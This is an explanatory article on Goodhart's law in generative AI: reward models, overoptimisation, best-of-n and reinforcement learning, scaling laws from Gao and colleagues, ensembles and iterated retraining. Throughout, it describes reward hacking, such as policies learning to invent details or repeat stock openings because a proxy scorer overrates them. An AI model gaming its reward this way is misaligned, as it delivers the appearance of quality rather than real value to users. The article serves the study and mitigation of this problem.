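# Goodhart's law and proxy rewards in generative AI

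## Reward models, proxies and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to stop tracking what it used to measure once people make it a goal. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and machine learning researchers now apply it to generative models, the programs that produce text, images or captions. Developers can rarely compute the quality they want from such a model (the *target*), so they train the model to raise a score that stands in for it (the *proxy reward*). At first, the two usually improve together. Training past the point where the target stops improving is called *overoptimisation*, and *reward hacking* is when a model raises its score through features that do nothing for the target.

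Image captions show why developers need a proxy. Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog asleep on a red sofa, with a blue ball on the floor. One caption reads "A brown dog asleep on a red sofa." Another reads "A brown dog sleeps on a red sofa near a blue ball while a child watches from the doorway." The first omits the ball, and the second adds a child who isn't in the photograph. Which caption is better depends on the reader. The invented child would mislead a blind person who wants to know what is in the room, while an archivist looking for pictures of balls would not find this one through the short caption.

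There is no formula for choosing the better of the two captions. A program would first have to identify what the photograph shows, which is the captioning model's own task. It would then need weights for omission against invention and for detail against length, and nobody has written those down. People can look at the photograph and say which caption they prefer, but training requires scores for far more captions than anyone can pay people to read.

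### From comparisons to a score

Because human judgements are expensive, developers usually collect a limited number and train a neural network, the *reward model*, to predict the rest. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Marks out of ten are harder to use, since one annotator's seven may be another's five. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with an extra output that returns a single number. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built theirs this way from GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model for image captions also needs the image as input.

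The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the short caption 2.0 and the long one 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$ is about 0.77, so the model predicts that 77 annotators in 100 would choose the short caption. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.26 if the annotator picks the short caption and 1.46 if the annotator picks the long one. In the second case, training shifts the weights to narrow the difference between the two scores.

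The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and Gao and colleagues had to shift each reward model's scores until the starting model averaged zero before they could compare reward models. The formula also doesn't capture why annotators disagreed. A 77 per cent preference might come from a crowd in which everyone leans slightly towards brevity, or from one in which a quarter of the readers always want the ball mentioned, and the reward model learns the same number in both cases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces much of the later trouble to this step. Training reduces preferences that vary with context to one uncalibrated number, and that number comes to depend on easily produced features that tend to accompany approval,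 such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting.

### Optimising against the score

The generative model that developers train or sample from is called the *policy*. The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Developers draw $n$ captions for the photograph, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. There is no selection when $n = 1$, but when $n = 1000$ the caption they keep is the one that scored highest out of a thousand, and the reward model may have scored it too high by mistake.

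To say how far such a procedure has moved the outputs from where they started, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution $p$ and a starting distribution $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

and natural logarithms give the result in units called nats. Imagine a policy that can produce only the two captions above and starts out choosing each half the time. After training it chooses the short one 90 per cent of the time. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. Had the policy moved to choosing the long caption 90 per cent of the time, the answer would also be 0.37. KL divergence is a measure of distance travelled, and it carries no information about whether the journey was worth making.

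For best-of-n, the KL distance has a closed formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which assumes that ties between outputs are negligible. Four samples give 0.64 nats, a thousand give 5.9 and sixty thousand give 10. At large $n$, each further 0.69 nats requires twice as many samples.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In the standard form that Wang and colleagues give, the policy $\pi$ maximises the expected score minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training:

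$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises distance from the starting policy. The exact solution multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In the two-caption example, with scores of 2.0 and 0.8, the policy chooses the short caption 77 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and more than 99.999 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1. A smaller $\beta$ therefore gives the same reward model, including its errors, more influence over the policy.

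KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also had a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for comparable changes in reward.

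An update also needs a baseline, some notion of what counts as a high score for this particular prompt. A photograph of a dog on a sofa is easy to caption and a crowded market is hard, so a raw score of 1.0 might be poor for one and excellent for the other. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method and the one Gao and colleagues used, usually trains an additional network to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, dispenses with that network. It draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and measures each against the others:

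$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four captions of the dog with scores of 2.0, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.1 have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.68. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives relative scores, called advantages, of 1.47, 0.15, −0.29 and −1.32. The update raises the probability of the words in the first two captions and lowers it for those in the other two, with a cap on the size of each step.

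GRPO rewards the least bad of four bad captions. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero. Otherwise, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, differences of hundredths produce advantages as large as differences of whole points. If the captions are equally good and the hundredths are noise in the reward model, the policy trains on that noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

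### What Goodhart said

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The remark appeared in *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings in 1976, identifies the paper as the first to mention the law.

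In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they steered a measure of the money supply. Each bank picked the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relation to incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central banking blog reposted without giving its origin, adds that the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen. The account, which reads as Goodhart's own, calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" with some limited empirical observation behind it and no deeper analysis.

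The wording most people quote came some twenty years later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the audit of British universities in her 1997 paper *‘Improving ratings’*, reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000), a web page on the law's wording, describes her as following Hoskin. Writers on AI often get these credits wrong. For example, Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training from human feedback, attributes Strathern's sentence to Hoskin and dates Goodhart's to 1984, the year of a reprint.

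Strathern's version is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is more useful here because it says that a regularity breaks down, meaning a correlation that held while nobody was using it for control. Neither version explains why this happens. In the monetary case, part of the answer was that banks and other institutions reacted, and McIntyre quotes an old encyclopaedia entry to the effect that they can easily devise new types of financial asset. Training a captioning model involves no such institutions, so any explanation there must be different.

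### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can destroy the relation between a goal and its proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. Suppose the reward model's score for a caption equals its true quality plus a random error. Whoever picks the top-scoring caption out of a hundred picks partly for quality and partly for a lucky error, so the winner will on average be worse than its score. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected quality of a caption with score $s$ is

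$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If quality accounts for three quarters of the variance in scores and error for the other quarter, a caption that scores 4 has an expected quality of 3. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four variants, because expected quality still rises with the score. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the trusted reward first rose and then fell, so they conclude that either the errors had some other distribution or another mechanism was at work.

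Extremal Goodhart can produce such a fall, because optimisation leaves the region where the proxy was fitted and accurate. Suppose the annotators compared captions of ten to forty words, and the more detailed ones were mostly better. A reward model that has learned "more detail is better" will also apply that rule to a three-hundred-word caption that invents a breed, a mood and a history for the dog. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, where a simple rule fits the observed range but fails outside it. They separate it from a change of regime, where the relation itself is different beyond some boundary, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed. A scorer that reads only the first sixty words of a caption has such a boundary, because nothing after word sixty affects the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal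 Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a quantity that had only been a sign of quality. People who look carefully at a photograph tend to write captions that are both longer and more accurate, so favoring longer captions is reasonable when choosing among finished human ones. A developer who requires the policy to write at least eighty words gets the length without the care. Unlike extremal Goodhart, this failure occurs even at lengths that were common in the data. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as their example for text.

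Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a company might gather captioned photographs from the web and keep those whose captions score highest as training data for its next model. Sellers who learn of this can advertise their goods in captions packed with phrases that raise the score, and the company's filter will then select the advertisements. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this pattern with Campbell's law, which arguably came before Goodhart's and holds that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt it. They treat incentives as a related case. An agency that pays its caption writers according to the score, for instance, may find that they use more colour words because these raise it.

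These kinds of Goodhart effect often occur together, and several of them could contribute to a three-hundred-word caption that includes an invented child. It is less clear whether a policy under training ever counts as the second party in the adversarial case, since the updates can push it toward a reward model's errors even if it has no aims of its own.

### Two gaps

Wang and colleagues define a *proxy gap*, the difference $r^{*} - \tilde r$ between the true objective and the proxy reward. It helps to split this in two. Let $\ell$ be the score that would reproduce the annotators' choices perfectly. Then

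$$r^{*} - \tilde r = (r^{*} - \ell) + (\ell - \tilde r)$$

The last bracket is the gap between the reward model and the labels it learned from. A reward model that saw few pictures with several animals may not have learned that annotators dislike a wrong count. More comparisons or a larger network narrow this gap, and we can estimate it with held-out comparisons, at least for captions like those in the data. Lambert lists three sources of error from a 2023 talk by John Schulman. Two of them contribute to this gap: the network cannot represent the preferences exactly, and it overfits its training sample. The third is training the policy too hard against the reward model.

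The first bracket is the gap between the labels and what people want. Hurried annotators glance at a small picture, fail to notice that the doorway is empty, and choose the caption with the charming child. A reward model that predicted every one of those choices would have perfect accuracy on held-back comparisons and would still teach the policy to invent children. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Buying more labels of the same kind does not help. Routinely handing the comparisons to another AI model does not help either, because the policy then optimises towards that model's approximation of human judgement, including its blind spots.

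Lambert also contrasts overoptimisation with overfitting and calls it a problem of measurement, not of generalisation. That description fits the gap between the labels and what people want better than it fits the gap between the reward model and its labels. In the simulations by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model supplied the labels and also served as the *gold reward*, the trusted measure that training never optimises. The labels were therefore correct by construction, yet the gold reward still fell. This shows that a reward model's failure to generalise from its labels is enough to cause overoptimisation, but this design cannot show how much faults in the labels would add.

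A reward is *verifiable* when a procedure can compute it by comparing a result with an answer known beforehand, such as the recorded colour of the sofa, without asking a person or a model for an overall grade. Such a reward is narrow, as Wang and colleagues point out, because nothing outside the comparison is checked or rewarded. It can be trusted only if other conditions also hold, starting with the recorded answer being right.

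## Language models optimised against a simulated human judge

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used paid human labellers in an early measurement of overoptimisation in language models, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained GPT-3 models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or fragments of words), using PPO with a KL penalty against a reward model built from labellers' comparisons. Moderate optimisation worked well. Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written summaries of the same posts 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent.

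To find out how far they could optimise policies against the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several against an earlier version of it, varying the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the labellers' approval fell increasingly below the reward model's prediction, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their choices.

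ROUGE, an older and cruder proxy, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to maximise ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models. ROUGE matched labellers' judgements about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50 per cent, the level of chance, on summaries from the policy trained on human feedback.

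The training data took thousands of hours to label, and each additional data point on a curve of human approval requires more labelling. Measuring these curves for reward models of many sizes would cost far more than a research group can normally afford.

### A model in place of the labellers

To avoid the cost of human judges, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in their place. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project on training GPT-3 to follow instructions. It scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as the preferred one. The researchers used 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the rest to test them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, using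 best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored its answers with the gold model along the way. They scaled gold scores to a variance of one, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of a hundred, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the gold score of the top answer to this riddle rose again with larger samples. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

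### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues described the average gold score $R$ as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning, respectively, they found

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

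The coefficient $\alpha$ represents the early gain, and $\beta$ represents how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which is also written $\beta$.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the peak occurs.) The gain falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice the distance of the peak.

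With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples:

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first ten samples give almost three quarters of the possible gain. Going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 takes more than forty times as much computation and makes the answers slightly worse. The whole gain is lost only at about 200 billion samples per prompt, so with these coefficients the amount of computation best-of-n needs is a fairly good protection against its worst results.

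Reinforcement learning has no such protection, because KL divergence grows much faster with effort. The slope of its curve is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which reaches zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The peak's height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.8. Because the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ is in an exponent, a small error in $\beta$ can move the predicted peak a long way. If $\beta$ is actually 0.36, the peak moves from 20 nats to 35. The same ten per cent error in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 6.2 nats to 7.7.

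The evidence for the best-of-n law is stronger than the evidence for the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples, and it accurately predicted the scores when they later ran the experiment up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the early part of each curve and checked the fit against the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails close to the starting policy. A version with $\log(1+d)$ avoids this problem but extrapolated worse.

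They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores, which kept rising.

### What shifts the peak

Larger reward models delayed the fall and softened it. In the best-of-n experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly in step with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning a single value of $\alpha$ served for every size, and only $\beta$ shrank as the reward model grew. By the formula above, a smaller $\beta$ with the same $\alpha$ means a peak that is both later and higher. (Gao and colleagues attribute the bend in the curve mainly to extremal Goodhart.)

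More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. They suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data, and found weak support for this.

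Policy size mattered less than expected, though only two sizes were compared. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical for the two policies.

Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty challenges standard practice more than their other results do, because the penalty is the usual defence against overoptimisation. In their runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A heavier penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, as ending training early would have done. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, but with no measurable gain in the gold score, so it widened the gap between the two. They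 warn that this finding may be especially sensitive to training settings, and they used no KL penalty in their other reinforcement learning experiments.

### Several reward models instead of one

If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, another with different errors may not. To test this, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

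Suppose the five models score one answer 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 0.2, and another 1.5, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.3. Ranking by mean favours the first answer, 1.6 to 1.4, even though its scores vary much more. The two cautious rules both favour the second. Its lowest score is 1.3, against 0.2 for the first. The first answer's variance is 0.5, and subtracting half of that from its mean gives 1.35, just below the second answer's 1.40.

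Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues using openly available models, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion, and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They added a condition in which they swapped 25 per cent of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. In best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimisation, but the plain mean did once the labels were noisy. With proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved final gold scores over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent when labels were clean and 75 per cent when they were noisy.

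In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation without removing it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which left the policy with a markedly lower gold score. The penalty is thus more useful than Gao and colleagues' finding suggests, provided that something else has already dealt with the worst errors in the reward.

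An ensemble protects only against errors that its members do not share. All five of these reward models started from the same pretrained network, so a mistake inherited from pretraining could raise all five scores without causing the disagreement that would reveal it. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. According to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), they found that ensembles work better when the members are pretrained separately with different random seeds.

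That takes far more computation than fine-tuning five copies of one model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even the copies take up memory and computing time throughout training. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* proposes a design that uses less of both by putting several small output layers on one shared network. However, the shared network is the part that Eisenstein and colleagues found it useful to vary.

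### Fresh labels

Another remedy is to stop every so often, collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues did not try this but used their law to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total gain is

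$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

so retraining adds $\beta d\log k$. In the example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, splitting the distance of 4.5 into four rounds would add about 2.5 to a gold score of 1.8.

That figure is too good to take at face value, because the bonus comes from restarting each round on the steep first stretch of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. The predicted bonus would also grow without limit as the rounds became shorter. Gao and colleagues expected the result to break down beyond some number of rounds, which they left to future work.

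Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining with small models: a policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. Each round supplied comparisons on 1,000 instructions. After one round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than roughly 200 nats from its starting point, and fell below the starting policy's score. After four rounds, each beginning from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

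Training the reward model on all the old comparisons plus the new ones worked best. Some of that advantage comes from having more data, but more data can't explain all of the improvement. Reward models trained only on the latest round also prevented the collapse, and they had no more comparisons than the first one did. Fresh comparisons therefore help because they cover the kind of answer the policy now gives.

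These experiments don't test the formula $\beta d\log k$, which assumes that the policy continues in short steps from where the last round left it. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 PPO steps in every round, long enough to overoptimise. Continuing from the previous policy was then the worst of their options, and its average gold score never got above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A new reward model could not undo what the policy had learned from the old one, whereas returning to the starting policy discarded both the good and the bad changes. With the larger proxy, starting from a blend of old and new policies did considerably better, so the case for a full reset may weaken as reward models improve.

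### What a simulated judge cannot show

The gold model is itself a flawed reward model, as its scores on the riddle show. At 30,000 samples, the winning answer was that a pothole lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this at 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given to "A sponge", though anyone who knows the riddle would reverse that order.

Faults of this kind matter most when the proxy and gold models share them. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as a reason their setting might not carry over to the real world, and all their models came from the GPT-3 family. If both models overrate a confident tone, a policy that learns to sound confident will raise both scores and appear to improve. The peaks in such simulations may therefore come later than they would with human judges. Coste and colleagues swapped 25 per cent of labels, but this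 also only roughly imitates human error, since random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons and mistakes that most labellers share do not.

Reward models vary widely in how well they stand in for people. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tested ten of them on a cleaned set of comparisons between chatbot answers. The best, Starling-34B, chose the preferred answer 80 per cent of the time, and the worst, Beaver-7B, did so 46 per cent of the time, below chance. Starling-34B's scores also followed human ratings reasonably well, while GPT-J's followed them poorly. The results are weakened by the use of GPT-4 to clean the data and decide which answer counted as better, but they still make it hard to accept a gold model because of its size alone.

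Lambert describes a check by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that stays closer to human judgement. Its researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model, and scored it with both. When the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting quirks of the half used to train the first model. The check misses exploitation of any preference that both models would learn from their data.

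Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with real labellers, so it cannot be a product of the simulation, but no results from real labellers support the exact formulas.

### Which findings have held

Coste and colleagues reproduced the general shape of the curve with open models, and Wolf and colleagues saw it in their first round. Two experiments from autumn 2026 use much larger gold models and test some of the more specific findings, though neither directly tests the two laws.

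Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, take up the question that Gao and colleagues left open, namely how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. They treat it as a problem of picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, with only noisy comparisons to go by. If $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, the gain can be at most

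$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second term arises because the best of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, the data cannot support any further gain. The bound then levels off rather than falling, so it limits what a well-chosen policy can achieve but does not explain the decline after the peak.

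To test how the amount of data affects the results, Aouad and colleagues had a gold model of 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The peak gold score rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 57 per cent for a straight line. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The fits are therefore strong evidence that returns on extra comparisons diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only a quarter. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train a new one, so the result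 remains untested under reinforcement learning.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also reports an advantage for larger reward models. Its reward models are language models that read two short stories and name the better one, some immediately and others after writing out their reasoning. The gold model, which has 32 billion parameters, learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79 per cent of the votes left out of its training. The policies were trained with online direct preference optimisation, which uses the preferred and rejected story in each pair directly and draws new pairs from the current policy. The researchers compared policies by converting the gold model's verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

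For a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with judges that answered immediately, the peak rating rose from 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Making the judge much larger than the policy therefore still improved the result. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

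The finding that policy size hardly matters has held up less well. Under a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, Raychev and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run, at about step 460. Under an immediate judge, larger policies did better. Gao and colleagues had measured their peaks by KL divergence, not training step, so the two results could both be true if KL divergence grew faster per step for larger policies in the newer setting. But it is no longer reasonable to assume that a reward model that is safe for a small policy will stay safe for a large one over the same length of training.

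The new evidence on the KL penalty is compatible with the old. Raychev and colleagues varied the equivalent setting in their method and got their highest gold ratings with the weakest restraint they tried. These runs lasted 260 steps and gold ratings improved over the observed range, so the restraint may only have kept the policies from reaching better answers with more optimisation.

The largest revision is that higher accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably make a judge produce a stronger policy. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the immediate ones at every size, yet in seven of eight matched experiments the immediate judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating. Similarly, a version of one reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a stronger policy than a version from later in its training with 82.3 per cent. These results count against the suspicion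 of Gao and colleagues that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust, although accuracy and loss are not quite the same measure.

It is uncertain how much better the policies trained under immediate judges were, because the gold model was also an immediate judge and came from the same Qwen3 family. In one matched pair of runs, the gold model rated the immediate judge's best policy highly even though 94 per cent of that policy's stories opened with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the two kinds of policy, and it chose the story from the policy trained under an immediate judge in 42 of 80 comparisons.

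## Mathematical results on when optimising a proxy does harm

With simulated judges, the gold score rises and then falls, but fitting a curve to the scores does not explain why. Several mathematical results offer explanations, each under assumptions that may not hold in a real training run. The simplest model, the noise model behind regressional Goodhart, does not produce a fall on its own.

### Independent noise

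Let $V$ be the quality of an output, $X$ the reward model's error and $U = V + X$ the score. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$. To predict quality from the score, we look for the multiple $kU$ that leaves a remainder, $V - kU$, uncorrelated with $U$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(V - kU,\ U) = \sigma^2 - k(\sigma^2 + \tau^2) = 0$$

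For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated also means independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. This gives the formula for regressional Goodhart:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\, u$$

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a proxy gain of 4 gives an expected target gain of 2. The fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind never makes expected quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range.

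For normal scores, when the best policy under a KL penalty raises the average proxy score by $m$, its KL divergence is $m^2/(2(\sigma^2+\tau^2))$ nats. With both variances equal to 1, a proxy gain of 4 corresponds to a divergence of 4 nats, 2 from the change in quality and 2 from the change in error. In this case, the proxy rises linearly as $2d$ and the target as $d$, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence.

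Gao and colleagues use this model to interpret the coefficients in their two laws. Their proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to $d$, with a slope greater than $\alpha$. They attribute this difference to regressional Goodhart, the loss caused by noise. They attribute $\beta$, which bends the curve downwards, mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this interpretation, retraining on fresh labels reduces only the extremal part, because the predicted benefit depends on $\beta$ and not on $\alpha$.

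The interpretation is more convincing for best-of-n sampling, where $\alpha$ is the slope at the starting policy. In the reinforcement learning law, $\alpha$ is the gold score at $d = 1$, so measuring divergence in bits instead of nats would move part of one coefficient into the other. The coefficient $\alpha$ also can't separate noise from causal Goodhart, because Gao and colleagues expected the two to look much the same in their data.

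### Rare, large errors

A real reward model may break both assumptions of the noise model. Normality matters more than one might expect. Suppose that caption quality has a standard deviation of 1 and that the reward model is exact, except that it overrates one caption in a thousand by 10 points, regardless of quality. Best-of-n sampling then gives these results:

| Samples | Chance of drawing an overrated caption | Expected quality of the caption kept |
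|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.50 |

Quality rises and then falls, even though the error is independent of quality. Quality recovers slightly at 10,000 samples because about ten captions are then overrated, and the highest-scoring of these is also the best of them.

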